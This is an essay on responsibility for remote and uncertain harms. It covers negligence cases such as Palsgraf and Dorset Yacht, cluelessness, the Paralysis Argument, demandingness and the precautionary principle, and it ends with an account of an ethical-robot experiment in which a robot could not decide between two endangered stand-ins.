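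Moore and his colleagues had about two months to act. They first tried to have Poddar confined, the most drastic response open to them. After the police released him, they did not try a milder one, such as telephoning Tarasoff's parents.

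## Long causal chains and other people's choices

Remoteness is the number of steps, accidents and choices by other people between an act or omission and a harm. Several steps lay between the therapists' failure to warn Tatiana Tarasoff and her death, and the last was their patient Poddar's decision to kill her. People often feel less responsible for a remote harm than for one that follows immediately.

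Each step in a causal chain is another point where it can stop. Suppose a harm needs ten events in a row, and each has an 80% chance of following the one before. The chance of the harm is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11%. If each event has a 99% chance, the figure is about 90%. A chain with only one step, which has a 5% chance, is less likely to end in harm than either, so the caretaker learns very little about the risk by counting steps.

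Comparing two causal chains with the same probability of harm shows whether length matters in itself. Suppose a loose slab has a 1-in-1,000 chance of falling on a resident and killing her. A leaking gutter is just as likely to kill a resident, but first the water must run onto the stairs and freeze, she must slip, and the handrail must give way. If both repairs cost the same, it is hard to see why the caretaker should mend the slab first, since a resident would lose as much in either death.

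A longer chain offers more places to break it. The caretaker could mend the gutter, salt the stairs or fix the handrail, and the cheapest of these may cost very little, so a longer chain can make his duty stronger. The chance of harm is also harder to estimate for a long chain, because small errors about each link multiply. If each of the ten links has a 90% chance instead of 80%, the chance of harm is about 35% instead of 11%.

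### Fireworks on a railway platform

Courts have had to decide in negligence cases how far along a causal chain a careless person remains responsible. The best-known American discussion is Cardozo's opinion in *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (1928). Helen Palsgraf was standing on a platform when two men ran for a departing train. One guard reached out from the train to help one of the men aboard, and another pushed him from behind. The passenger dropped a small package wrapped in newspaper. It contained fireworks, which exploded when they fell. The shock knocked over some scales at the other end of the platform, and the scales injured Palsgraf.

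She won in the lower courts and lost the final appeal by four votes to three. Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the guards might have been careless with the man's package but had not wronged Mrs Palsgraf, because nothing about the package suggested danger to someone standing so far away. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," he wrote. Since the railway had broken no duty to her, he saw no need to ask how closely its conduct was connected to her injury.

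Judge Andrews, dissenting in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, thought that everyone owes the whole world a duty not to take unreasonable risks. A person who breaks it must compensate whoever is hurt, as long as the carelessness is the "proximate cause" of the injury. By "proximate" he meant only that the law stops tracing consequences at some point for reasons of convenience, public policy and rough justice, which he called "practical politics" rather than logic.

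Andrews imagined a driver who carelessly hits a car that, unknown to him, is full of dynamite. The explosion kills a pedestrian nearby and cuts a man sitting at a window a block away. Ten blocks away, a startled nursemaid drops a baby. Andrews agreed that the baby could not recover damages, but he thought this was because the collision and the fall were too weakly connected, not because the driver had no duty. He wrote that courts should consider distance in time and space because other causes are more likely to intervene over a greater distance, so even he treated distance only as a sign that other causes may have intervened.

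Mrs Palsgraf's distance from the explosion did not decide *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company* (1928) for the majority. When the New York Court of Appeals refused to rehear the case, it said that even if she had been nearer than its first opinion suggested, nobody could reasonably have foreseen such an injury from a package not known to contain explosives.

Cardozo's test is more useful to someone who still has to decide what to do. Andrews argued that an injury to someone on the platform was likely once the fireworks had exploded, but the guards could not have known about the fireworks. But Andrews is persuasive when he says that a driver who speeds down Broadway is negligent whether he hits another car or misses it by an inch. A duty to take precautions likewise exists before anyone is hurt, even if nobody ever is.

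### Foreseeing the kind of damage

For forty years English law had a rule closer to Andrews's view. In *Polemis* (1921), stevedores carelessly knocked a board into a ship's hold, causing a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Nobody could reasonably have expected a spark, but the Court of Appeal held the charterers responsible because the fire was a direct result of the carelessness.

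In *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), usually called *The Wagon Mound (No 1)*, the Privy Council rejected the *Polemis* rule. The wharf owners had sued over the Sydney Harbour fire, which was unforeseeable on the evidence in that case. The oil had also congealed on the wharf's slipways and interfered with their use. Under *Polemis*, this minor damage would have been enough to make the company that had chartered the *Wagon Mound* pay for the fire as well.

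The Privy Council thought it unjust that a slight fault with trivial foreseeable results should make someone liable for every direct consequence, however grave. It gave the example of two people who suffer the same unforeseeable damage, when only one also suffers foreseeable damage. The old rule would compensate that person for both kinds and give the other nothing. The judges therefore asked whether a reasonable person should have foreseen the kind of damage that occurred. They thought it equally wrong to let someone escape liability for indirect damage if he could have foreseen the intervening events that led to it, so a long causal chain is not in itself a defence.

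The word "kind" raises the same problem as cutoffs on small probabilities, because the answer depends on how the harm is described. Almost any harm is foreseeable if it is described only as "damage", and none is if the description is detailed enough. The Privy Council chose a description between these extremes when it asked whether damage by fire was foreseeable. Similarly, the caretaker should consider the risk of a collapse rather than the risk of each bracket failing.

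### Who pays and who must take care

These rules decide who must pay after a harm has happened. They keep damages in some proportion to fault and limit how far along a causal chain courts extend liability. Neither purpose justifies ignoring the risk of the same harm beforehand.

A New York rule that Andrews mentioned shows the difference between the limit of liability and the limit of duty. If sparks from a negligent railway set fire to a man's haystack and then his house, he could recover his loss, but a neighbour whose house burned in the same fire could not. Suppose that a spark guard costs a railway $5,000 a year and would remove a 1-in-100 annual chance of a fire. The fire would destroy ten houses worth $200,000 each, but the railway would have to pay only for the first. It would therefore expect to pay $2,000 a year in damages, while the expected harm is $20,000 a year. A railway that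 treated the limit on its liability as the limit of its duty would not buy the guard, although Hand's formula clearly requires it once all ten houses are counted.

Foreseeability differs from other limits on liability because it also limits what people can prevent. The station guards in Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad could not take precautions against fireworks they had no reason to suspect, whatever the law said about compensation. A rule for preventing harm should therefore require that the harm be foreseeable, but it should not exclude foreseeable harms just because courts consider them too remote for compensation.

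### Another person's decision

A human choice might seem to break a causal chain in a way that ice or a spark does not. Lawyers call an event that breaks the chain a *novus actus interveniens*, a new act that comes between the original fault and the damage. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970), the House of Lords considered when a person's act breaks the chain.

In September 1962, three officers took a group from a borstal, an institution that detained and trained young offenders, to Brownsea Island in Poole Harbour. The officers had instructions to keep the group under control, but went to bed. Seven of the offenders escaped during the night, took a yacht and hit another one, which they then boarded and damaged further. All seven had criminal records, and five had escaped from borstals before. The second yacht's owner sued the Home Office. No court had yet heard evidence, so the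 judges assumed that these allegations were true and asked whether the officers could have owed the owner any duty.

The Home Office argued that nobody is responsible for the wrongs of another adult who is not his employee or agent. Lord Reid replied that the claim was about the officers' own carelessness. He accepted that a later human act can break the chain, but not if it was "something very likely to happen". He did not think it mattered whether the act was innocent or criminal. Foreseeability alone was not enough, since even winning a lottery is foreseeable. Reid cited a Scottish case from 1889 in which a promoter advertised that a balloon would land at a recreation ground. It came down in a nearby field, and the crowd rushed in and ruined the crops. Each spectator chose to run into the field, but the crowd's behaviour was easy to predict.

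Four of the five judges held that the officers could owe the yacht's owner a duty. Lord Morris started from the general rule that nobody has to control another adult to protect strangers, but found an exception where there is a "special relation" between them. Here the officers had a right to control the boys and knew that they might try to escape. The California court later reasoned similarly about therapists and their patients. Lord Pearson wrote that "control imports responsibility", but he limited the duty to taking reasonable care that the boys did not interfere with the boats. Keeping watch might have been enough. The officers did not owe the yacht's owner a duty to keep the boys locked up, and the owner could not have complained if they had sent the boys home by train.

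Viscount Dilhorne dissented because he could find no precedent for such a duty and no logical place for it to end. Escaped prisoners may foreseeably steal a series of vehicles and break into houses many miles away, which is a serious difficulty for any test based on foreseeability alone. Pearson left open whether the duty would still apply once the boys were fully at large. If the duty comes from control, there is some reason for it to weaken as the control does, although the officers could still have prevented the distant burglaries by staying awake.

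Reid's requirement that the act be very likely also works badly as a guide to precautions. In the Court of Appeal's *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981), a woman wanted the council to pay for nearly £30,000 of theft and damage by squatters in her house. The trial judge, citing Reid's words, had ruled that this damage was too remote. Suppose that someone responsible for an empty house expects a 1-in-10 chance of £30,000 of damage by squatters, and can prevent it by boarding up the windows for £500. The boards would remove £3,000 of expected harm, so they are worth buying even though squatters are unlikely to come.

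Another person's wrongdoing can still affect which precautions are acceptable. Suppose a man threatens to burn down any building his former wife lives in. A landlord could protect his other tenants by refusing to rent her a flat, but she would lose a home because of someone else's crime, and the man would have got what he wanted. The landlord has a much better case for fitting smoke alarms and calling the police. The man's free choice is a strong reason not to put the burden on his victim, though it does not remove the danger or the duty to deal with it.

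### Doing, allowing and the bystander

*Dorset Yacht* concerned people with a job to do, and the law requires much less of a passer-by. Reid said that merely being near a person in distress creates no legal duty to help, though "there may be a moral duty to do so". Dilhorne gave the example of a stranger, who could leave a child to drown in a pond without being liable in negligence.

This follows from a distinction between doing harm and allowing it. In *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), the UK Supreme Court described the legal version as the difference between making matters worse and failing to confer a benefit. In general, negligence law imposes no duty to protect someone from injury.

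The facts of that case show why the line is hard to draw. Deka Chambers' *Judgment handed down in Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024) explains that a man called Kendall was trying to warn drivers about black ice, but stopped when police officers arrived at an accident there. After the officers left, someone died in another accident on the same ice. The claimants argued that the police had made matters worse, because Kendall would otherwise have continued his warnings. The Supreme Court held that the police owed no duty to the victim of the second accident.

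The philosopher Philippa Foot distinguished starting a harmful sequence of events from allowing it to continue. She noted that a person can allow it either by failing to stop it or by removing something that was holding it back. According to the claimants, the officers had removed such an obstacle. The law allows for such claims. 39 Essex Chambers' *Tindall and Another (Appellants) v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police (Respondent)* (2024) lists preventing someone else from helping as an exception to the rule on omissions, along with having special control over the source of the danger and taking on responsibility for protecting someone.

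*Dorset Yacht* is hard to classify. The officers allowed the damage by going to sleep, but they had also brought the young offenders to an island surrounded by boats. According to 12KBW's *Liability for omissions*, the Supreme Court has remarked that one could see the case as one of creating a danger.

Some philosophers deny that the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters at all. James Rachels compared two men who each stand to gain an inheritance if a young cousin dies. The first drowns the child in the bath. The second plans to do the same, but finds the child already drowning after a fall and watches him die. The second man seems as bad as the first, but he has the same motive and could easily save the child. The distinction is more plausible when helping requires a large sacrifice. Few people think a man must give up his leg to save a stranger, but he certainly may not kill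 a stranger to keep it.

This suggests that a bystander and a guardian differ mainly in how much they must do. Suppose a passer-by notices the crack in the walkway, which carries $10,000 of expected harm. Phoning the owner would cost her $5 in time and trouble and has a 1-in-10 chance of leading to a repair that would not otherwise happen, so the call reduces expected harm by $1,000. Even if she may give her own costs ten times the weight of harm to others, the call counts as only $50, so she ought to make it. On the same weighting, she need not pay for the repair.

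The caretaker must look for cracks as well as arrange the repair, because he has the keys and the knowledge, and the residents rely on him. Giving him the job also avoids the problem in the gas pipe case, where each of the five neighbours might leave it to the others. But if he refuses to act, the danger remains, and the passer-by's call matters more.

### Lenman's cluelessness objection

Some causal chains are too long for anyone to follow, and James Lenman used them in a 2000 paper to attack consequentialism. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* summarize his argument. Actions that affect who comes to exist usually have enormous consequences that nobody can work out. Many important actions do this, and many trivial ones help bring such actions about. The foreseeable consequences of what people do are therefore a tiny part of the total, so a theory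 that judges actions by their consequences gives almost no guidance.

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. Even a tiny delay almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. That child's whole life and descendants are then results of the help. This rules out the idea that the effects of an action fade over time.

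The good and bad effects will not actually cancel out. If each unforeseen effect is equally likely to make the world one unit better or one unit worse, the total will on average be about 8 units from zero after 100 effects and about 80 units from zero after 10,000. So the unforeseen effects of helping the old lady will probably outweigh the benefit to her, for better or worse.

Greaves argues that this does not matter to someone who judges acts by expected value. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her, and the evidence gives no reason to think one more likely than the other. The two possibilities should therefore get equal probabilities, so they cancel when the expected values are compared, even though the actual effects will not cancel. She calls cases like this simple cluelessness.

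Greaves's argument depends on a principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and its general form leads to contradictions. The chance that a book of unknown colour is red seems to be one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much smaller if each colour is a separate possibility. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be true, although nobody has yet stated it exactly. A person who knows nothing about a coin should surely give heads and tails the same probability. Her reply is convincing in the case of the old lady, because every story about the effects of helping her has an exact counterpart about not helping.

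### When the evidence points both ways

Other cases have no such counterparts. Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where we have some reasons to think one action will have better long-run effects, different reasons to think the other will, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. The usual estimates of its value count the young children it saves. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so a donor isn't justified in assuming that they balance exactly.

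One response is for the donor to use a whole range of probabilities. If giving does better on some of them and worse on others, she needs a further rule:

- A liberal rule permits any option unless some alternative does better on every probability in the range. She may then either give or not give.
- A restrictive rule permits an option only if no alternative does better on any of them. Neither option passes, so she has no permissible choice.
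- A third rule makes it indeterminate whether she may give. Greaves thinks this best explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable.

Under the restrictive rule, disputed long-run effects make every option wrong, which is the paralysis a threshold should prevent. The liberal rule avoids this problem, so it is more practical for a duty to act.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between the two kinds of case fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. One reason to doubt this distinction is that even the road-crossing example is not perfectly symmetrical. Seeing someone help might make onlookers kinder, and the delay might make drivers impatient and careless. If every decision has slight evidence of this sort on both sides, cases differ only in how strong that evidence is. Greaves's own doubt is that choosing a job or giving up caffeine has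 the same structure as her bednet example, yet few people feel clueless about those decisions.

Others think Lenman's objection is weaker than it appears. *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action can be expected to do better, even if nobody knows how any single act will turn out. Suppose a kind act does 1 unit of known good, and its unknown effects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1,000 units. One act has only about a 50.04% chance of making the world better. If a million people each perform one such act and the unknown effects are independent, the chance that they do good overall is about 84%. A forum essay with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, adds that whether something matters is a separate question from whether anyone can track it.

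### Which untraceable effects to ignore

Repairing the walkway would send residents by another route for a few days and so change which children some of them have. The caretaker may ignore this because he has no evidence that it would make the future better or worse than leaving the crack would, so it gives him no reason to prefer either choice. This differs from ignoring a risk because it is small, since the unknown effects may well be larger than the danger from the crack.

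The same reasoning does not excuse a factory that releases a solvent expected to cause one extra case of cancer among a million people. Doctors may never be able to identify the patient it harmed or trace how it did so, but the evidence clearly shows that releasing the solvent is worse for people's health than containing it. A rule that ignored every harm nobody could trace to a victim would permit some highly predictable harms.

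Suppose the repair will raise rents, which may push some tenants into less safe buildings, but may also encourage other landlords to mend their own walkways. On the earlier figures, the direct gain is $2,000. If reasonable estimates of the side effects run from $5,000 of harm to $5,000 of benefit, the total could range from a loss of $3,000 to a gain of $7,000. The caretaker has little hope of narrowing that range, and he should repair the crack. Nobody should be able to escape a duty by citing disputed distant effects, or to create one by inventing a catastrophe. A government that plans to regulate every walkway in the country is in a different position, because it has the resources to study the effect on rents and far more to lose by guessing.

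Even if an action's unknown benefits and harms balance perfectly, people who believe that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one cannot simply offset the distant deaths the action causes against those it prevents. The Paralysis Argument starts from this problem.

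## How a duty to prevent harm can lead to paralysis

A rule about harm could paralyse the caretaker in four ways:

- Anything he does might hurt someone, and he must not expose people to risk, so the rule forbids every course of action.
- Every repair is worth making, but there is always another one, and the repairs take all his time and money.
- He must not leave the walkway open, because it might collapse, and he must not close it, because the residents would have to cross a busy road instead.
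- Two walkways are about to fall, he can reach only one in time, and nothing tells him which to choose.

These problems have different causes, so solving one may not solve another. For example, limiting the hours he must work won't help him choose between two walkways.

### When every act puts someone at risk

If everyone had a right not to be exposed to any risk by others, no one could drive, hire a builder or make toast with neighbours nearby. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Dropping the right and permitting any risk whose total benefits outweigh its total harms would avoid the problem, but it would also allow a company to endanger a few people whenever its customers gained enough.

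Holm examined two ways to keep the right. The first sets a threshold, but he found no adequate account of where to put it. The second drops the assumption that rights are absolute. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy holds that people may impose some risks on others without their consent, and that at least in some cases they must compensate anyone they harm. He argues that strong enough reasons can justify infringing a right. For example, someone who suddenly falls ill may take medicine from another person's large stock if they would otherwise die and have no time to ask, even though this infringes the owner's rights.

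Smith doubts that this works for toast. The reasons for making toast are trivial, so the neighbour's right would have to be even more trivial, but people usually think that a small pleasure can never justify infringing a right. McCarthy also has to explain why making toast is acceptable and Russian roulette is not, even when the gun has so many empty chambers that the roulette is safer. He appeals to intentions, since only the man with the gun means to endanger somebody. Smith replies with a man whose toaster is broken. A third party offers to make him toast if he fires the gun at his neighbour. The man wants only the toast, yet firing the gun is hardly more acceptable than in the original case.

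Compensation could be owed for imposing a risk or only for causing harm. Suppose a driver has a 1-in-a-million chance of killing one of the 10,000 pedestrians she passes in a month, and a death counts as a $10 million loss. If she must pay for the risk, she owes each pedestrian a tenth of a cent and cannot set out until she has arranged to pay them all. If she must pay only for harm, she can drive, but she cannot compensate a pedestrian she kills. Holm concluded that McCarthy's own proposal brings the paralysis back. Endörfer sees compensation as part of a compromise for activities that are highly beneficial and would be extremely burdensome to ban. That is a sensible account of who should pay after an accident, but it doesn't explain why the driver was entitled to impose the risk.

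Hansson's criterion, that a risk must be part of a fair system that benefits the person exposed, offers an explanation. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but pedestrians may also drive, ride in ambulances and buy food that arrives by road, so each of them is better off than if nobody could drive. Russian roulette fails the test no matter how many chambers are empty, because its victims gain nothing from a system that permits it. The criterion therefore separates the two cases without relying on the gunman's intentions.

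The test's weak point is that it doesn't settle what counts as a "system". The owners of a factory whose smoke drifts over one poor district might claim that everyone there benefits from industry as a whole. The smoke might pass the test if it is judged as part of the whole economy, but it would probably fail if it is judged as an arrangement between the factory and the district. Requiring the system to be fair excludes the worst cases, but someone still has to decide which risks and benefits to count together.

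### The Paralysis Argument

People can make this kind of exchange only with risks they can roughly estimate. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, consider effects that nobody can foresee. They argue that anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it should try to do as little as possible. Their example is a drive to the supermarket to buy milk, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

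1. The drive slightly delays other people. Like helping the old lady across the road, it may therefore change who is born and much of later history.
2. These changes will kill some people and save others, and the driver has no reason to expect more of one than of the other.
3. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it, and also stronger than the reasons to benefit people.
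4. The reasons to bring about a benefit are no stronger than the reasons to allow one.
5. If she stays at home and sits still, she merely allows whatever happens later.
6. The unforeseeable effects matter far more than the milk.
7. She should therefore sit still.

The first premise requires only a significant chance that a trip will change who is born. To support the second, MacAskill and Mogensen cite figures that American motorists have three or four accidents in a lifetime and that about 3 in 1,000 accidents are fatal. On those figures, roughly one in a hundred of the drivers who exist because of the trip will be in a fatal crash. But the trip also prevents the births of other drivers, some of whom would have been in fatal crashes.

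Two examples support the claims about reasons. In the first, from Philippa Foot, a man is driving a jeep to save five people from the tide, and he can reach them in time only by running over someone who is blocking the road. Most people think he must not drive on. If reasons to save people were as strong as reasons not to kill them, he should drive on. In the second, a woman can use the only vial of a drug to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five. She should plainly let the five be saved, so the fact that she would be doing the saving herself has no special weight.

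Some numbers show how the premises combine. Suppose that causing a death counts as −3, allowing one counts as −1, and a saved life counts as 1 whether she saves it or allows it to be saved. Whatever she does, one distant death and one distant rescue are equally likely:

| Choice | If a distant death follows | If a distant rescue follows | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| drive | −3 | 1 | −1 |
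| sit still | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Each additional pair of possible effects adds another point against driving, and a trip has a great many such pairs. The multiple doesn't have to be three, because any extra weight on doing harm, however slight, would outweigh the benefit of getting the milk given enough pairs.

MacAskill and Mogensen also use a simpler case, in which a person can earn $1 by shaking a sealed box that contains two enchanted dice with an unknown number of sides. A total below the average saves a life, and any other total kills someone. They think that people who believe in constraints should refuse to shake the box, and that ordinary life is very much like shaking it.

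The argument would forbid people from preventing harm as well as from shopping, so the caretaker would have to leave the walkway alone. A rescued child affects everyone she meets and may have children of her own, so a rescue probably changes the future more than a trip to the shops does.

### Replies that MacAskill and Mogensen reject

They regard this conclusion as absurd, so they look for a premise to give up. Lenman would say that effects nobody can foresee are morally irrelevant. They object that "foreseeable" can't mean having a probability above one fixed cutoff. Someone might be about to press a button whose chance of killing one person is just below the cutoff. If she learns that it might kill a million, she clearly has to think again. This is a good objection to a fixed cutoff, but it leaves open whether effects should count when the evidence favours neither choice.

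Another reply is that other people's decisions come between the drive and the deaths. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine an arms dealer whose customer, a brutal dictator, will buy the same weapons elsewhere if the dealer refuses. The dealer should still refuse, even though other people will choose to fire the weapons. A long causal chain is no excuse either. If an illusionist tells a woman that pressing a button on a box will result in the death of a man in the front row, and she presses it, she has killed him, even though the box contains millions of mechanisms that nobody understands.

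The problem remains even if, as one might argue, the drive cannot harm later people who would never have lived without it. Those people will also affect others who would have lived anyway, and MacAskill and Mogensen expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected owes their existence to the drive.

MacAskill and Mogensen are less confident that sitting still only allows harm. If an earthquake throws a man on top of someone and he stays there until she suffocates, he seems to kill her by staying still. In a case they take from Warren Quinn, Henry must stay motionless to hold a net that will catch five falling people, but if he does, dust will settle on a circuit and set off an explosion that kills someone else. They agree with Quinn that it is permissible for Henry to stay still, which suggests that staying still usually counts as allowing harm. They add that even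 if their argument did not require people to sit still, it would probably require something almost as unpleasant, such as acting on every impulse and never making a plan.

### A life spent on the distant future

Their preferred answer is to make the distant future the purpose of what people do. Someone who works to prevent an engineered pandemic is weighing long-run benefits against long-run harms, rather than weighing a carton of milk against harms over the next thousand years. They cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. The published version of *The Paralysis Argument* also recommends this answer.

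This is very demanding, because only actions that serve the distant future are exempt from the argument. The driver may buy milk only if it somehow helps her serve that future. MacAskill and Mogensen accept this. They point out that consequentialism is just as demanding, and conclude that believers in constraints may have to stop objecting to it on that ground.

One critic argues that even this life would not escape the argument, because anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes a long and terrible one more likely. If harms count for more than benefits, the critic says, the chance of causing suffering on that scale should forbid the work. This is a serious objection, but whether it succeeds depends on how much the work raises each chance. Suppose harms count three times as much as benefits, and a project raises the chance of a very good future by 1 percentage point and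 the chance of an equally bad one by 0.2 points. The harm then counts as 0.6 against a benefit of 1, so the project is permissible. The drive is not, because its good and bad effects are equally likely. The critic is right if nobody can tell whether long-term projects do much more good than harm, and the earlier discussion of cluelessness gives some reason to fear that nobody can.

The same critic points out that having a child has the same structure, since parents cannot predict what their descendants will do. Most people who believe in constraints don't think it is wrong to have children, so they may already reject some part of the argument.

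### Replies that keep the constraint

Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, instead explores limiting the constraint, so that doing harm is no worse than allowing it if the behaviour did not increase anyone's risk beforehand. The trip to the supermarket is as likely to save any given person as to kill them, so on this view the driver may go.

MacAskill and Mogensen had considered a similar reply and offered a counterexample. A town can buy an ambulance whose software will stop it braking for a pedestrian if running him over is necessary to save more people on board. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances, yet MacAskill and Mogensen think the town may not use it. Many readers will agree, but the case differs from the drive because the town, unlike the driver, has arranged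 in advance for a particular pedestrian to be run over in response to his presence, which sharply raises his risk at that moment. The dice are a harder case for Unruh's view, which seems to permit shaking the box for a dollar if the same people are equally likely to be killed or saved.

In *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell discusses a suggestion by David O'Brien that relies on the doctrine of double effect. Under this doctrine, harms a person intends or uses as a means are harder to justify than harms she merely foresees. The driver doesn't intend any distant deaths or use them as a means, so the constraint doesn't apply to them. She must still weigh the harms she foresees against the benefits, as a consequentialist would.

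Double effect permits too much harm. The man in the jeep needs the person on the road only to be out of his way, not to die, so the doctrine alone would let him run that person over to save five. Chappell suspects that people object to this mainly because the victim is so vivid, and that they ignore distant victims because they are less vivid. If so, the constraint against harming may be no better justified for vivid victims than for distant ones. But vividness cannot be the whole explanation, since posting a bomb to a stranger is just as wrong as handing it to him.

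The weakest premise in the Paralysis Argument is that the constraint applies at full strength to the drive's distant effects. Suppose a motorist cuts in front of a man on his way to rob a bank and delays the robbery by three minutes. She is a cause of that particular robbery, but nobody would say that she harmed the bank's customers. The trip to the supermarket similarly changes which crashes happen without making crashes more likely. The trip is worse for the people who die as a result, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would be worse for them.

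The arms dealer is the hardest case for this answer because his refusal would not lower anyone's risk either. But he knows what the weapons are for, and selling them makes him a willing partner in the killings. This gives him a separate reason to refuse, while the driver has no such reason to stay at home. The caretaker may therefore have the walkway repaired, even though the work will change who is born.

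### Duties that never run out

A person who is free to act may still have no time for anything except preventing harm. Suppose a $4,000 gift to a charity saves a life, and a woman earns $60,000 a year. Peter Singer's principle requires her to give the first $4,000, because the money matters less than a life. The same is true of the next $4,000. After ten gifts she has $20,000 left, and the principle still applies.

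Singer accepted this. The strong version of his principle requires people to keep giving until another gift would cause them or their dependants as much suffering as it would relieve. He also offered a weaker version, under which nobody has to give up anything morally significant, but he thought even this version would greatly change how people in rich countries live.

In *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), Garrett Cullity argues that people should consider how much they have given in total, rather than ask afresh before each gift whether they must give. He also argues that the extreme demand undermines itself. People have a duty to help others partly so that those others can have friendships, families and projects of their own. If it were wrong to have a life containing these things, nobody could have a duty to help anyone else have one. Since people do have such duties, living such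 a life must be permissible.

Cullity's argument is attractive because it starts from what makes help worth giving, but it is not decisive. A neighbour might be right to save a man's piano from a fire even if the man is wrong to keep it when selling it would save a life. The argument also does not set an exact limit. It protects friendships and serious projects much better than expensive holidays, so rich people would still have to give a good deal.

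Liam Murphy's *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) proposes a more definite limit. People need do no more than what their share would be if everyone did theirs. If a problem would disappear once each of 100 million people gave $500, each owes $500, even if most of the others give nothing. But suppose two children are drowning in front of two passers-by, and one passer-by walks away. The other saves one child and can easily save the second. It would be monstrous for her to stop because she had done her share.

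A higher probability threshold reduces the number of duties people have but does not limit the total burden. If the building was in bad enough condition, the caretaker could ignore every risk below 1 in 1,000 and still have more work than he could finish. The limit therefore has to apply to the burden, and it should be looser for help that is very easy to give, as the second drowning child shows.

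### When precaution forbids every course

The caretaker can be stuck even when he faces only one danger. Suppose his rule is to avoid any action that might kill someone. The walkway might collapse if he leaves it open, a car might hit a resident if he closes it, and a builder might die repairing it, so the rule forbids all three options.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle lead to paralysis. These versions require regulators to stop an activity that might do serious harm until somebody shows that it is safe. Sunstein objects that regulation can also be dangerous. Strict testing of medicines protects patients from side effects, but other patients may die while they wait for the drug. Limits on nuclear power may lead to more coal smoke. A regulator who took the strong principle literally could therefore neither regulate nor decline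 to, because either choice might do serious harm. Sunstein has few objections to weaker versions, such as the one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

In practice, the principle does seem to give advice. Sunstein argues that this is because people apply it only to the dangers they notice and overlook the dangers of the alternative. This persuasively explains how people can follow an inconsistent rule without feeling paralysed, but it applies only to versions of the principle that treat every possible harm alike.

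Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that the precautionary principle needs a consistency test. Each version of the principle specifies how much evidence of a danger is needed, how grave the danger must be and what precaution to take. A version may recommend a precaution only if it would not also forbid it. If several precautions pass, the regulator should prefer the less costly ones. Steel uses climate change as an example. Emissions could cause a catastrophe in a scientifically credible way, but he sees no comparable evidence that cutting them would cause one, so the principle recommends cuts without also forbidding them.

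Suppose the caretaker's rule forbids any course with more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of a death this year. Leaving the walkway open carries a 1-in-1,000 chance. If closing it sends people on a detour across the road, and the detour carries a 1-in-50,000 chance, the rule forbids leaving the walkway open and permits closing it. The caretaker was paralysed because a rule with no threshold forbids both.

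If the road carries a higher risk, a 1-in-2,000 chance of a death, the rule again forbids both courses. The caretaker could look for another option, such as a temporary bridge, or raise his threshold to 1 in 1,500, which would permit the detour and still forbid leaving the walkway open. But if he moves the threshold until the rule permits only one course, he is choosing the course with the lowest risk. Steel's test is a good way to detect an inconsistent rule, but the caretaker still has to compare the dangers when every course is dangerous.

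### Two robots and a hole

Comparing dangers does not help if they are equal. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes an early experiment that produced this kind of failure on purpose, using small wheeled robots in an arena measuring 220 by 180 centimetres. One robot, A, had to drive to a goal while avoiding a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Another, H, stood in for a human and drove straight towards the hole, which it could not detect. H turned away from obstacles, so A could save it by getting in its way.

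Every half-second, a program on a laptop simulated about 30 moves that A could make and predicted where both robots would go in the next 10 seconds. H could travel about 70 centimetres in that time. In the paper's illustration, a safe result scores 0, a slow collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10. If H would be equally safe whatever A did, A chose a move that was safe for itself. Otherwise, it chose the move that was least dangerous for H, even if that risked a collision between them.

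The rule had no threshold for probability, but the 10-second limit served as one for immediacy, since a fall 11 seconds away did not count. With one robot to protect, A succeeded in every run. The researchers then added a second stand-in, H2, and started both at the same distance from the hole. They ran this test 33 times:

| Robots saved | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| both | 3 | 9% |
| one | 16 | 48% |
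| neither | 14 | 42% |

These counts come from *On internal models, part 2* (Winfield, 2014), a blog post about the experiment. In the 14 failures, A had enough time to save one robot, but it started towards one, turned towards the other almost immediately, and lost so much time that both reached the hole. When A succeeded, small differences in the robots' starting positions and times had usually broken the tie. For example, the program might detect danger to one robot half a second earlier, and A would already be moving towards it.

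The team could have added a rule for breaking ties. They left it out because they thought such a rule should be based on ethics rather than engineering, and because they wanted to test a balanced dilemma. The failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a robot would freeze in ordinary conditions. It does show how harmful indecision can be, since saving either robot would have been better than saving neither.

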